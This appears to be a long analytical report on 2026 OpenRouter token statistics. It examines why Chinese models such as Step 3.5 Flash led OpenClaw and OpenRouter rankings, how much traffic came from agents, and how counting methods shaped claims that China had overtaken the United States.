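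OpenClaw tutorials told beginners to look for free models. On 3 February, *OpenClaw 配合 OpenRouter 免费模型保姆级教程* (2026), a Chinese guide to using OpenClaw with OpenRouter's free models, recommended Trinity Large Preview from the American company Arcee. *Chapter 2* of Datawhale's Chinese tutorial series recommends signing up for OpenRouter and using free models "such as Step 3.5 Flash", with no payment needed for any of the exercises. Its sample settings already contain a free Qwen model instead, so the recommendation changed as new offers appeared.

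According to OpenClaw, its "models scan" command reads OpenRouter's list of free models, tests them and can make one the default. Datawhale's *Chapter 5* lists the ranking criteria as image support, then tool-call speed, context length and number of parameters. Step 3.5 Flash doesn't accept images, so the command would have ranked it below any free model that did. Step 3.5 Flash's users probably found it in other ways.

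#### After the free offer

The free version was still available on 2 April, according to OpenRouter, but by 3 May its address led to the ordinary model. The offer seems to have ended between those dates, although *Model Roundup* still listed a free tier in early May.

Many people were willing to pay. In mid-April, OpenRouter showed 30.6 billion prompt tokens in one day for the paid version, about two thirds of its total for the whole period covered by the March page. On 3 May, it showed 51.6 billion for the ordinary model. *Model Roundup* reported that Step 3.5 Flash ranked seventh on OpenRouter that week, with use up 28% from the week before.

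It is harder to tell how much the model's use fell, because the 1.57 trillion free tokens in March may have covered a month or a week. If it was a month, the average was about 52 billion a day, almost the same as in early May. If it was a week, the average was 224 billion a day, and use would have fallen by more than three quarters by early May.

Tencent's Hy3 Preview is a clearer example of how a free model can attract large numbers of users before anyone knows how good it is. Tencent released it on 22 April and made it free until 8 May. The model was soon first on OpenRouter with 2.15 trillion tokens in a week, although *Model Roundup* found no detailed reviews of it.

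M2.5 also had a free version on OpenRouter by 5 April, when a model catalogue listed it. That version may not have existed in March, and by late May it processed only 10.3 billion tokens a week, according to OpenRouter's *MiniMax M2.5 (free)* (2026). Kimi K2.5 had a price on all the OpenRouter pages described here from that spring, so free access is unlikely to explain its success.

### Setup and promotion

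StepFun promoted its model heavily in the days when the model reached first place in daily OpenClaw use. On 4 March it released the weights from two earlier stages of training and Steptron, the software it had used to train the model, according to GMT8 Press.

The release could have drawn attention to the model, but it wouldn't have added tokens directly. Developers who downloaded the weights to train their own versions would have run them outside OpenRouter, on their own or rented computers. Developers who only wanted to use the model had little need for the new files, because the finished weights had been available since February. Any attention would have had a larger effect because the model was free to try.

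The Product Hunt post *Step 3.5 Flash* described the model as "built for OpenClaw agents". StepFun released the model only two days after Steinberger adopted the name OpenClaw, and about ten weeks after he published the first version of the program. StepFun designed the model for agents in general and probably did not build it around OpenClaw.

The post also praised a "seamless" connection to OpenClaw. Connecting through OpenRouter was easy, because the user only had to enter a key and the model's name. StepFun's own subscription took more work. Its setup guide told customers to choose "Custom Provider", enter a web address and then edit a settings file, because OpenClaw's setup program assumed a context of only 16,000 tokens. Without that edit, the agent could use only about a sixteenth of the model's context. The extra work gave users another reason to connect through OpenRouter, where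 their tokens counted toward the leaderboard.

The subscription, Step Plan, can't have caused the March sweep, because StepFun announced it ten days after the City News Service article.

#### OpenClaw's own recommendations

Until some time after M2.5's release, OpenClaw's documentation strongly recommended a Claude subscription with Opus 4.6, citing the model's strength with long contexts and its resistance to prompt injection. It also advised against weaker models for agents with access to tools, and gave Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku as examples. A later revision replaced the recommendation of Claude with general advice to use the strongest recent model available.

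The documentation featured M2.5 more prominently than Step 3.5 Flash. The revised pages used M2.5 as a fallback (the model OpenClaw switches to when the main one fails) and recommended it to people who wanted to run a model at home. By mid-March, users could also select it from a menu during setup, according to OpenClaw (2026).

This may have made M2.5 better known, but most of the use it encouraged wouldn't appear in the ranking, because the fallback example connected directly to MiniMax and home use also bypasses OpenRouter. OpenClaw's March instructions for OpenRouter didn't use any of the three models as the example.

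### Speed and adequate quality

The three models were fast, which makes an agent more pleasant to use. At 170 tokens per second, Step 3.5 Flash would produce the 6,000 tokens in the example task in about 35 seconds. A model a third as fast would take 1 minute 46 seconds. The difference is noticeable when someone is waiting for an answer, but it matters little for an agent that sorts email overnight.

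Step 3.5 Flash also loses some of its speed advantage because it writes more, and the extra text takes time to generate. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, it produced 260 million tokens, compared with an average of 11 million for similar models, according to *Model Roundup*.

In ordinary use, the model's long answers added little to its total token use. On the day shown on OpenRouter's page from 2 April, reasoning and answers together made up about 3% of the free version's tokens. Such a small share would have kept the extra cost low for paying users too.

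StepFun worked on the problem soon afterwards. In *Step 3.5 Flash Series New Release! Available to All Step Plan Users!*, John_Stepfun announced a version that used 14% fewer tokens for about the same reasoning scores. A new low-thinking mode used 56% fewer, with a slight drop in scores. The company had noticed that some OpenClaw users gave difficult steps to a large model and frequent, simple ones to a small model. If this was common, a model could process a great many tokens because it was good enough for the simple steps, even if its users didn't think it was the best.

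An agent also has to call tools correctly. On τ²-Bench, which tests conversational agents that use tools, Step 3.5 Flash scored 88.2 and Kimi K2.5 85.4, according to StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash*. GPT-5.2 scored 85.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 92.5. Design for Online's *MiniMax* gives 95.3% for M2.5, but that figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which may have used different tasks or settings.

These scores suggest that all three models could call tools well enough for routine work. They don't explain why people preferred them to GPT-5.2, and the OpenClaw tests covered earlier found much larger gaps on harder jobs. Context length wasn't a special advantage either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro could handle about 1 million tokens.

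OpenClaw users thought more highly of Kimi K2.5 than of Step 3.5 Flash. *Best OpenClaw Model Guide* (2026), on the blog of the technology company Tenten, named five models that dominated community discussions in March: M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 also led community votes in April, according to Remote OpenClaw's *Best AI Models for OpenClaw in 2026* (2026), although that guide preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall. Step 3.5 Flash's absence from Tenten's list fits the view that many people used it because it was free rather than for its reputation.

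### Separating the explanations

A low price and adequate quality weren't enough to put DeepSeek V3.2 in the top three. It cost 14 cents per million input tokens in early May, about half as much as M2.5. It tied with M2.5 for consistency on Claw-Eval and scored 85.2 on τ²-Bench, almost the same as Kimi K2.5. On price and these scores alone, it should have ranked above at least one of those two models.

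Timing may partly explain the difference. All three winners came out when many people were installing OpenClaw and choosing a model for it, while DeepSeek V3.2 was older. In the 2025 study, new open-weight models often gained substantial use within weeks, which suggests that OpenRouter's customers like to try new models. But several companies released models that winter, so timing alone doesn't explain why these three did best.

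The most-used model was not always the cheapest. In early May, Z.ai's GLM-5 Turbo topped OpenRouter's OpenClaw list at $1.20 per million input tokens, according to OpenRouter. It cost 12 times as much as Step 3.5 Flash, though still well below Claude's price. Z.ai had optimised the model for OpenClaw-style work, and enough users evidently found it worth the extra money.

Chinese users may have favoured Chinese models, especially during the "lobster" craze, but they weren't the main users of OpenRouter before it. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, 83% of tokens were in English and only 5% in simplified Chinese. Yang quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that Chinese models were "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies". The token data end before the craze, though, and Chinese tutorials were sending beginners to OpenRouter in 2026,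 so Chinese users could have made up a larger share of OpenClaw's traffic in March.

Free access is the best-supported explanation for Step 3.5 Flash's first place, because paid use was far too small to win it. The evidence doesn't show how much was due to the free version and how much to StepFun's promotion, since each made the other more effective. For Kimi K2.5, the evidence rules out a free offer as the main cause but doesn't show whether its price or its good reputation mattered more. M2.5 had a low price, a recent release and a prominent place in OpenClaw's documentation, and the traffic figures don't show which mattered most.

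The end of Step 3.5 Flash's free offer is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of price, because the model stayed the same while its price rose from zero to 10 cents. Daily OpenClaw token totals for the free and paid versions, before and after the change, would show how much usage depended on the offer. User counts would show whether people left or gave their agents less to do.

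## How much of OpenRouter's token surge came from agents?

About two thirds of the growth in OpenRouter's traffic between December 2025 and March 2026 came from agents, and OpenClaw alone may have accounted for a quarter. Agents explain why the number of tokens rose so fast, but not why so many of the new tokens went to Chinese models, because people can run an agent on any model.

### Weekly totals

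The table shows the surge in trillions of tokens. The first two rows are averages for a whole month.

| Period (2026) | Whole platform | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average week in January | 6.9 | – | – |
| Average week in February | 12.0 | – | – |
| 9–15 February | – | 4.12 | 2.94 |
| 16–22 February | – | 5.16 | 2.70 |
| 2–8 March | – | 4.19 | 3.63 |
| 9–15 March | 16.9 | 4.69 | 3.29 |
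| 16–22 March | 20.4 | 7.36 | 3.54 or 2.95 |
| 23–29 March | 22.7 | 9.86 | 3.01 |

The monthly averages come from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, economists who had access to OpenRouter's own records. The February figures by country come from the Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US*, which took them from the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Daily. The row for 2–8 March contains the figure that City News Service rounded to 4.2 trillion.

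*Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) gives the national figures for 16–22 March, and *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide) gives the platform total. The row for 9–15 March is calculated from the week-on-week percentage changes in both articles. The last row comes from *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li).

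One headline gave Chinese models' total for 2–8 March as 41.9 trillion tokens, which is ten times too high. OpenRouter's paid traffic for all of March was 76.9 trillion tokens, so Chinese models would have had to process more than half of that in one week.

The Chinese lead was interrupted in late February. Lv called 16–22 March the third straight week that Chinese models led, so that run began on 2 March. American models must have led in the last week of February, after trailing for the two weeks before.

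The monthly averages are a little low because Borri and colleagues counted only paid use. According to the weekly reports, OpenRouter processed 60 trillion tokens from 9 to 29 March. Subtracting that from the paid total for March leaves 16.9 trillion for the other ten days, or 1.7 trillion a day, but the platform was already averaging 2.4 trillion a day in the week of 9 March. Free models such as Step 3.5 Flash probably account for much of the difference.

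### How reporters calculated the national totals

The totals for Chinese and American models cover only the nine most-used models on OpenRouter. Lv's article shows this most clearly, because it names the nine models and adds up the tokens of the five Chinese and four American ones. Li presents 9.857 trillion and 3.007 trillion as the totals for Chinese and American models, but also gives 9.82 trillion and 2.99 trillion for those in the top nine. The two pairs are so close that they must be nearly the same count.

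In the week of 23–29 March, the two national totals add up to 12.9 trillion of the platform's 22.7 trillion tokens. The other 9.8 trillion, or 43%, went to models outside the top nine, and the reports don't assign them to any country. The unassigned share was 53% in the week of 9–15 March.

A country's total therefore includes only models that rank ninth or higher. Suppose one country has a single model that processed 2 trillion tokens, and another has five models that processed 500 billion each. If ninth place requires 600 billion, the first country's total is 2 trillion and the second's is zero, although the second country's models processed 2.5 trillion.

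This cutoff probably explains why two sources give different totals for American models for 16–22 March. Lv counted four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and reported a 7.3% rise to 3.54 trillion tokens, while AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide reported a 10.3% fall to 2.95 trillion. Both measured the change from 3.29 trillion the week before.

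The difference seems to come from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which appeared on OpenRouter in both a test version and an official version. Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) says it counted the two versions as one model in its top nine, which would free a place for a fourth American model. If the lower total counted them separately, it would have included only three American models, and the missing 0.58 trillion tokens would belong to the fourth. Whether reported American use rose or fell that week would then depend on whether the two versions were counted together.

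Some accounts also mistook Chinese models' share of tokens among the top models for their share of all tokens on OpenRouter. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, wrote on 25 February that Chinese models had 61% of total token consumption. That would have been at least 7.3 trillion tokens in an average February week, but the reported Chinese total for 16–22 February was 5.16 trillion, or about 43% of an average week's tokens. The 61% therefore almost certainly refers to a short list of top models.

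#### A count by company

Counting tokens by company leaves far fewer unassigned. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) used a different OpenRouter chart, which names the nine largest model makers each week and groups the rest as "Others". Over roughly the four weeks to mid-April, Chinese makers had 52% of all tokens, the American makers on the list had about 37%, and 11% were unassigned.

By this count the Chinese lead was about 1.4 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 in the top-nine count for 23–29 March. The periods differ, so part of the gap may reflect real changes in use, but the counting method clearly matters. OpenAI had nearly 10% of the tokens in CodeSOTA's count but no model in Lv's top nine, so it added nothing to Lv's American total. Lv's Chinese total also left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which had 12.7% of the tokens in CodeSOTA's count.

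Chinese models were ahead by either method in late March and early April. The narrow lead of 2–8 March is less certain, because the unassigned tokens could easily have outweighed it. OpenRouter's downloadable data covers the top 50 models each day, which would allow a more complete count.

### The share that came from agents

Borri and colleagues measured agent use from OpenRouter's records of whether a model finishes its turn by calling a tool. If it does, all the tokens in that request and response count as agentic.

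| Month | All paid tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 30.7 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| February 2026 | 47.9 | 21.5 | 44.8 |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6 |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8 |

From December to March, monthly paid traffic grew by 50.9 trillion tokens, and agentic tokens made up 33.3 trillion of the increase, or 65%. The share is almost the same when measured from January. Other use also grew, from 20.4 trillion tokens in December to 38.0 trillion in March, so OpenRouter's traffic would have risen quickly even without agents.

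The definition misses some agent use. An agent's last response is normally an answer to the user instead of a tool call, so it doesn't count. In the earlier 20-step example, the final step has 53,000 of the 680,000 prompt tokens, so the measure would miss about 8% of them. For a two-step task, it would miss about half. Leaving out free models probably lowers the March figure further, since OpenClaw users relied heavily on a free version of Step 3.5 Flash.

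The definition also includes some use that few people would call agentic. If a model in a chat program searches the web before answering, the response that requests the search counts.

#### Tool calls before 2026

Agentic use was rising on OpenRouter before OpenClaw existed. It accounted for 0.3% of tokens in January 2025, reached 15.4% in May, then fell and stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September. It has risen every month since Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Borri and colleagues treat that release as a turning point for what agents could do, though the timing alone doesn't prove it caused the rise.

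The share had already reached 21.5% by December, and OpenRouter dates OpenClaw's first activity on its marketplace to January, so the rise began before OpenClaw arrived. But the largest monthly jump, from 29.5% to 44.8%, came in February, when many people were installing OpenClaw for the first time.

Prompts had been getting longer too, mainly because of programming. *State of AI*, the OpenRouter study that ended in November 2025, found that programming requests often exceeded 20,000 input tokens while prompts for most other purposes stayed fairly short, according to the summary in *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*.

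These long requests had a large effect on the totals in later data. OpenRouter used a model to sort a sample of about 0.1% of requests from mid-June to mid-October 2026 by type of task. According to Borri and colleagues, a request for an agent task, such as carrying out a workflow, used 48,282 tokens on average, a coding request used 61,007, and any other request used 9,477. Agent tasks and coding each made up about a third of the tokens, though these averages imply that together they were only about a quarter of the requests.

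SaaStr, a publication for software companies, reports a similar pattern in tool use, citing a talk by OpenRouter's Chris Clark. About 55% of requests to one family of leading models offered tools. The models used them in 83% of those cases, so about 46% of all their responses ended in a tool call.

### When agents passed humans

Agents first used more tokens than humans on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) gives that year, but Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026) gives the date as 6 February 2025.

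In OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial*, a newsletter from 8 October 2026, Peter Walker, the company's head of data, wrote that agents had passed humans "on February 6th". He didn't give a year, but the monthly figures confirm that it was 2026. Agentic responses made up 44.8% of tokens that February, up from 1.0% in February 2025, when agents couldn't have been close to passing humans.

The reported growth also matches the data only for 2026. According to both accounts, agentic use rose 14-fold between the crossing and August 2026. In the data from Borri and colleagues, agentic tokens grew about 12.5-fold from February to August 2026, but several thousandfold from February 2025 to August 2026.

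OpenRouter's comparison uses a different definition of agentic use from the one in the monthly table. Each month the company labels every API key as agentic, human or mixed. It looks at signals such as how often the key's requests lead to tool calls, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. All the tokens from an agentic key count as agentic, including final answers. OpenRouter hasn't published the weight it gives each signal, so outsiders can't reproduce the labels.

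Mixed keys count toward neither side, so agents could pass humans before they had half of all tokens. For example, agents would be ahead if agentic keys had 42% of tokens, human keys 40% and mixed keys 18%. This may be why agents passed humans in early February but agentic responses didn't reach half of the monthly total until March.

The gap then widened quickly, with agents using 5.2 times as many tokens as humans in August and about 7 times as many by the last week of September. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the platform's total for October at 790 trillion tokens. The 76% share was up from 8% a year earlier. Counting responses that ended in a tool call gives a similar share, 76.8% of September's tokens.

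*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* describes the August figures, 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans, as weekly totals, but they are almost certainly daily averages over a week. Agentic responses used 269 trillion tokens in August, or 8.7 trillion a day, up from 5.4 trillion a day in July. At 7.3 trillion a week, the August total would have been only about 32 trillion. The ratio of agent to human usage is the same either way.

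Agents lead humans by much less in spending than in tokens, because most of their tokens are cached and cheap. The same newsletter roughly estimates that agents' bills in August were about twice those of humans.

### OpenClaw's share

By about 10 March, reports credited OpenClaw with 9.16 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. This must be a monthly figure, because OpenRouter ranks programs over a day, a week or a month, and 9.16 trillion tokens in a week would have been more than half of the platform's traffic.

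Paid traffic for the thirty days to 10 March was about 59 trillion tokens, estimated from the monthly totals by taking twenty days at February's average rate and ten at March's. OpenClaw's 9.16 trillion tokens would be 16% of that. Its real share was probably a little lower, because its total includes free use and the 59 trillion doesn't.

One analysis from the time put OpenClaw's share of tokens at 13%, but it isn't clear what period that covers. The figure may come from the same thirty-day count, since 9.16 trillion is 13% of about 70 trillion, a plausible monthly total once free use is included.

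Li cites unnamed analysts for a higher figure of about 20% "at its peak", but doesn't say when the peak was. This is consistent with the lower figures, because a program that averages 13% to 16% over a month could reach 20% on its busiest days. In mid-March, 20% of the platform's usage would have been about 3.4 trillion tokens a week.

OpenClaw's share of the growth was larger than its share of the total because it started from zero. OpenRouter's paid traffic rose from about 25 trillion tokens over thirty days in December, before OpenClaw appeared there, to about 59 trillion in the thirty days to 10 March. OpenClaw's 9.16 trillion tokens equal 27% of that increase. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because of free use, and lower still if some people would have run the same tasks in another program.

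Agentic responses used about 28 trillion paid tokens in those thirty days, so OpenClaw accounted for at most about a third of agentic use. Much of the rest probably came from coding agents.

Agentic use kept growing as OpenClaw's share fell. Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use* reports that OpenRouter's daily ranking on 26 May showed 154 billion tokens for OpenClaw and 629 billion for Hermes Agent. OpenRouter averaged about 3.9 trillion paid tokens a day that month, so OpenClaw accounted for about 4% and Hermes Agent for about 16%.

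### Would Chinese models have led without OpenClaw?

Chinese models led American models by 0.56 trillion tokens in the week of 2–8 March, the week City News Service reported. OpenClaw averaged 2.14 trillion tokens a week over the thirty days to about 10 March, nearly four times that lead. Whether Chinese models would have led without OpenClaw depends on how its tokens were divided between Chinese and American models.

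The table shows the national totals after subtracting 2.14 trillion tokens under different assumptions. Every calculation assumes that each OpenClaw token belongs to one of the nine models in those totals.

| Chinese and American shares of OpenClaw's tokens | Chinese lead without OpenClaw (trillions) |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.56 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.13 |
| 70% and 30% | −0.29 |
| 80% and 20% | −0.72 |

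The lead disappears if Chinese models have more than about 63% of OpenClaw's tokens. Kimi K2.5, Step 3.5 Flash and M2.5 each had more than 1 trillion tokens on the monthly list of 11 March, so together they had at least about a third of the 9.16 trillion total. If Chinese and American models split the remainder equally, the Chinese share would be about 66%, just enough to reverse the lead.

That result is too close to rely on. Some of OpenClaw's tokens must have gone to models outside the top nine, and removing those wouldn't change either national total. But OpenClaw's traffic that week may have been above its monthly average, in which case a smaller Chinese majority among its tokens could have accounted for the entire lead of 2–8 March.

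Chinese models' later lead didn't depend on OpenClaw. In the week of 23–29 March, they were ahead by 6.85 trillion tokens. If OpenClaw still had 20% of the platform's traffic, it used about 4.5 trillion tokens that week. Even if all of those tokens had gone to Chinese models, removing them would leave a lead of 2.3 trillion. The lead of 2.46 trillion in the week of 16–22 February would also have narrowly survived losing an average week of OpenClaw's traffic.

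These calculations assume that without OpenClaw, its users would have used no other program on OpenRouter. Some would have used another agent with the same model, so subtracting all of their tokens overstates OpenClaw's effect.

### The same tokens in two rankings

City News Service reported both that Chinese models had swept the OpenClaw leaderboard and that they had processed 4.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week. The OpenRouter total includes the OpenClaw tokens, so these are not two separate signs of the models' popularity. If OpenClaw users send Kimi K2.5 another billion tokens, its count rises by a billion on both OpenClaw and OpenRouter.

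The three models' OpenClaw tokens came to at least 0.7 trillion in an average week. That is about a sixth of the Chinese total for 2–8 March, if all three were in the top nine, and more than the Chinese lead that week. The OpenClaw use that put these models at the top of the leaderboard therefore also contributed to that lead.

The data on agents isn't independent either, because Borri and colleagues' monthly shares and OpenRouter's comparison of agents and humans come from the same company's records. When these figures agree, they confirm the totals and dates, but they can't show that people who use models elsewhere make similar choices. The tests of OpenClaw tasks described earlier provide separate evidence.

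### Volume and choice of model

A switch to agents wouldn't by itself change the ratio of Chinese to American token use. Suppose people use Chinese models for 4 trillion tokens a week and American models for 3 trillion. If everyone then switches from chats to agents that need five times as many tokens, the totals become 20 trillion and 15 trillion, and the ratio stays at 4 to 3. The ratio changes only if people choose different models for their agents than they did for their chats, or if agents use more tokens on some models than on others.

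Between the weeks of 9–15 February and 23–29 March 2026, the Chinese token total rose from 4.12 trillion to 9.86 trillion, while the American total rose only from 2.94 trillion to 3.01 trillion. The top-nine method exaggerates the contrast, but CodeSOTA's count also shows Chinese makers gaining a much larger share over the year.

Borri and colleagues offer some evidence that agents didn't raise usage of all models together. Weekly growth in agentic tokens for open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.04 with that for closed models, so a strong week for one group was almost no help in predicting the other's. Some American companies, such as NVIDIA and Arcee, also release open-weight models, but most of the heavily used ones that spring were Chinese. Growth in agents therefore didn't have to benefit Chinese and American models at the same time.

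New releases strongly affected which models gained. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro processed 3.96 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 March, 40% of the total for Chinese models. That total had grown by 5.17 trillion in two weeks, and MiMo-V2-Pro could account for up to three quarters of the increase. Step 3.5 Flash, which was free, came second with 1.49 trillion.

A change in where OpenRouter's users live is a less likely cause. As of 2025, about 47% of them were in the United States and 6% in China, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Chinese share may have grown during the OpenClaw craze, but it would have had to grow enormously to account for the Chinese models' gains. Price is a more likely cause, because it matters more when a task takes so many tokens. Measuring its effect would require agentic token counts broken down by model and by users' country, which none of the published figures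 provide.

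## Did the lead last, and does it show that China had overtaken the United States?

Chinese models were still far ahead in tokens on OpenRouter in early December 2026, after losing the lead only briefly in April. But this doesn't show that China had overtaken the United States in AI, because American models received about as many requests as Chinese ones, brought in more money, and scored higher on general tests of ability.

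### The ranking from April to December

The most-used model changed several times in spring. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was first in the last full week of March. A week later the top six models were all Chinese, with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus first, according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). Qwen3.6 Plus had come out that Thursday and had a free version. On Saturday it processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a one-day record for OpenRouter at the time.

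The table shows weekly totals in trillions of tokens.

| Week (2026) | Whole platform | Chinese models | American models | Most-used model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | Qwen3.6 Plus (free) |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 | 2.34 | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 |
| 3–9 August | 69 | 34.25 | 9.17 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
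| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 18.27 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 135.43 | 21.26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |

The June figures come from 宋 (2026), *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席*, and the July figures from 东方财富网 (2026), *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球*. For August, the national totals come from Global Times (2026), *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings*, and the platform total from 华侨网 (2026), *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？*. The October row comes from Chu (2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The last two rows come from two articles for the business news service Yicai: 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek，刷新纪录*, and 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*.

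By 5 April Chinese models had led for five weeks in a row. But 宋 counted the week of 1–7 June as only the sixth of a new run, so that run must have begun on 27 April. American models were presumably ahead the week before. The new run reached 32 weeks on 6 December.

Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that the five most-used models in July came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that all five had open weights. Later that month, headlines credited Chinese models with 14.1 times as many tokens as American ones. The ratio was that high largely because the national totals include only the nine or ten most-used models. Every Claude model dropped off the list that week, leaving one American model, and the American total fell from about 7.3 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion, before reaching 9.2 trillion two weeks later.

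The method no longer affects who is ahead. In the week of 23–29 November, the Chinese models in the top ten processed 66% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Even if every token outside the top ten had gone to an American model, Chinese models would have led by almost two to one. One DeepSeek release processed 100 trillion tokens that week, 40% of the platform's traffic, but the other six Chinese models in the top ten alone processed 3.6 times as many tokens as the three American ones.

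### OpenClaw in December

None of the three models from March was in OpenClaw's top ten in early December, but two of their developers had newer models near the top. StepFun's Step 5 Preview was first with 3.03 trillion tokens for the month, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash was third. Models from DeepSeek and Z.ai held the other three places in the top five. Moonshot AI had no model in OpenClaw's top ten, although its Kimi K3.1 Pro was seventh across all programs in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

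Chinese models held eight of the ten places and at least 77% of OpenClaw's tokens on the marketplace. The two American models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had less than 5% between them.

StepFun won this time with a more expensive model. According to 雷峰网's *全球开源前二，阶跃终于回来了*, Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters and costs $1 per million input tokens, ten times the paid price of Step 3.5 Flash. A 95% discount on cached tokens offsets part of the increase. With full caching, the prompts in the earlier 20-step example would cost about 8 cents, compared with 1.8 cents on Step 3.5 Flash.

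Topping the OpenClaw leaderboard also meant much less than it had in March. OpenClaw was now ninth among apps on OpenRouter's daily list. Its users consumed 10.5 trillion tokens, evidently in a month, only slightly more than the 9.16 trillion reported in March. OpenRouter's weekly traffic had grown about 14-fold since March, so OpenClaw's share fell from roughly 13–16% to about 1%.

### The case that the lead matters

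The best argument for taking the lead seriously is that OpenRouter's customers are free to switch models. The venture capitalist Tunguz says developers there can do so quickly and can compare price and performance every day. Users who found Chinese models poor value could have moved to American ones, but for 32 weeks most of the tokens in the top group went to Chinese models.

Customers also moved between companies. The lead passed from Alibaba to DeepSeek, then to Xiaomi and back to DeepSeek. Users were willing to try a model even when its developer was anonymous. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reports that one such model, Space Bunny Alpha, processed almost 14 trillion tokens in less than a week in September.

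Free offers explain Step 3.5 Flash's first place in March, but not the later lead. OpenRouter lists free versions separately, and in the week to 7 December the only free version in its top ten was Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model. Users apparently paid low prices for DeepSeek's tokens that week.

Chinese customers don't seem to account for it either. Chris Clark of OpenRouter said half of the company's volume came from the United States, according to SaaStr. In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang took the ranking as a sign of growing adoption by developers abroad. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, credits a wider choice of models, low prices, open weights and frequent updates.

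If this continues, it could hurt American companies financially. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An unnamed investor expected open models to handle 95% of companies' requests eventually. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to pay for their most advanced models with income from the remaining 5%, though each of those requests could bring in far more money.

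### The case that it proves little

OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) warns against treating the figures as global market share, because they leave out all usage outside the marketplace, including consumer apps. Tunguz acknowledges the same bias. A business that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy it directly and has little need for a marketplace. OpenRouter's customers can switch freely between models, which makes the ranking informative but also attracts the people who care most about price.

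Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, sees the lead as evidence of cost efficiency. According to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, he added that American developers were also cutting the cost of tokens while improving quality. Azeem Azhar, founder of the research group Exponential View, gives a similar explanation. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, quotes him as saying that copying a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet doesn't always take a Nobel laureate. Exponential View found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 72% to 33% in the year to June 2026.

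The Chinese-language site 华侨网 said it was hasty to conclude from the ranking that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI, though it considered the trend real.

Use of Chinese models also does not always bring revenue to Chinese companies, because an American provider that hosts a DeepSeek model keeps the payment for the tokens it processes.

The switching argument makes a convincing case that Chinese models were better value for money for much of the work that people send through OpenRouter. It can't show which country's models were more capable or did more valuable work.

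### Tokens, requests and spending

The size of the Chinese lead, and even whether there is one, depends on what is counted.

| Measure on OpenRouter | Period (2026) | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, nine most-used models | 19–25 October | 50% | 12% |
| Requests, largest developers | 19–25 October | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| Requests, four largest developers from each country | 30 November–6 December | 43.9% | 46.9% |
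| Estimated spending, by developer | Four weeks to mid-April | 22% | 78% |

#### Requests

In late October DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests, OpenAI 18.5%, Z.ai 10.7% and Anthropic 5.5%, according to OpenRouter. Another 20.1% went to a developer, evidently Google, whose name is missing from the text version of the chart. Google had no model in that week's top ten by tokens, so its requests must have been short on average or spread over many models.

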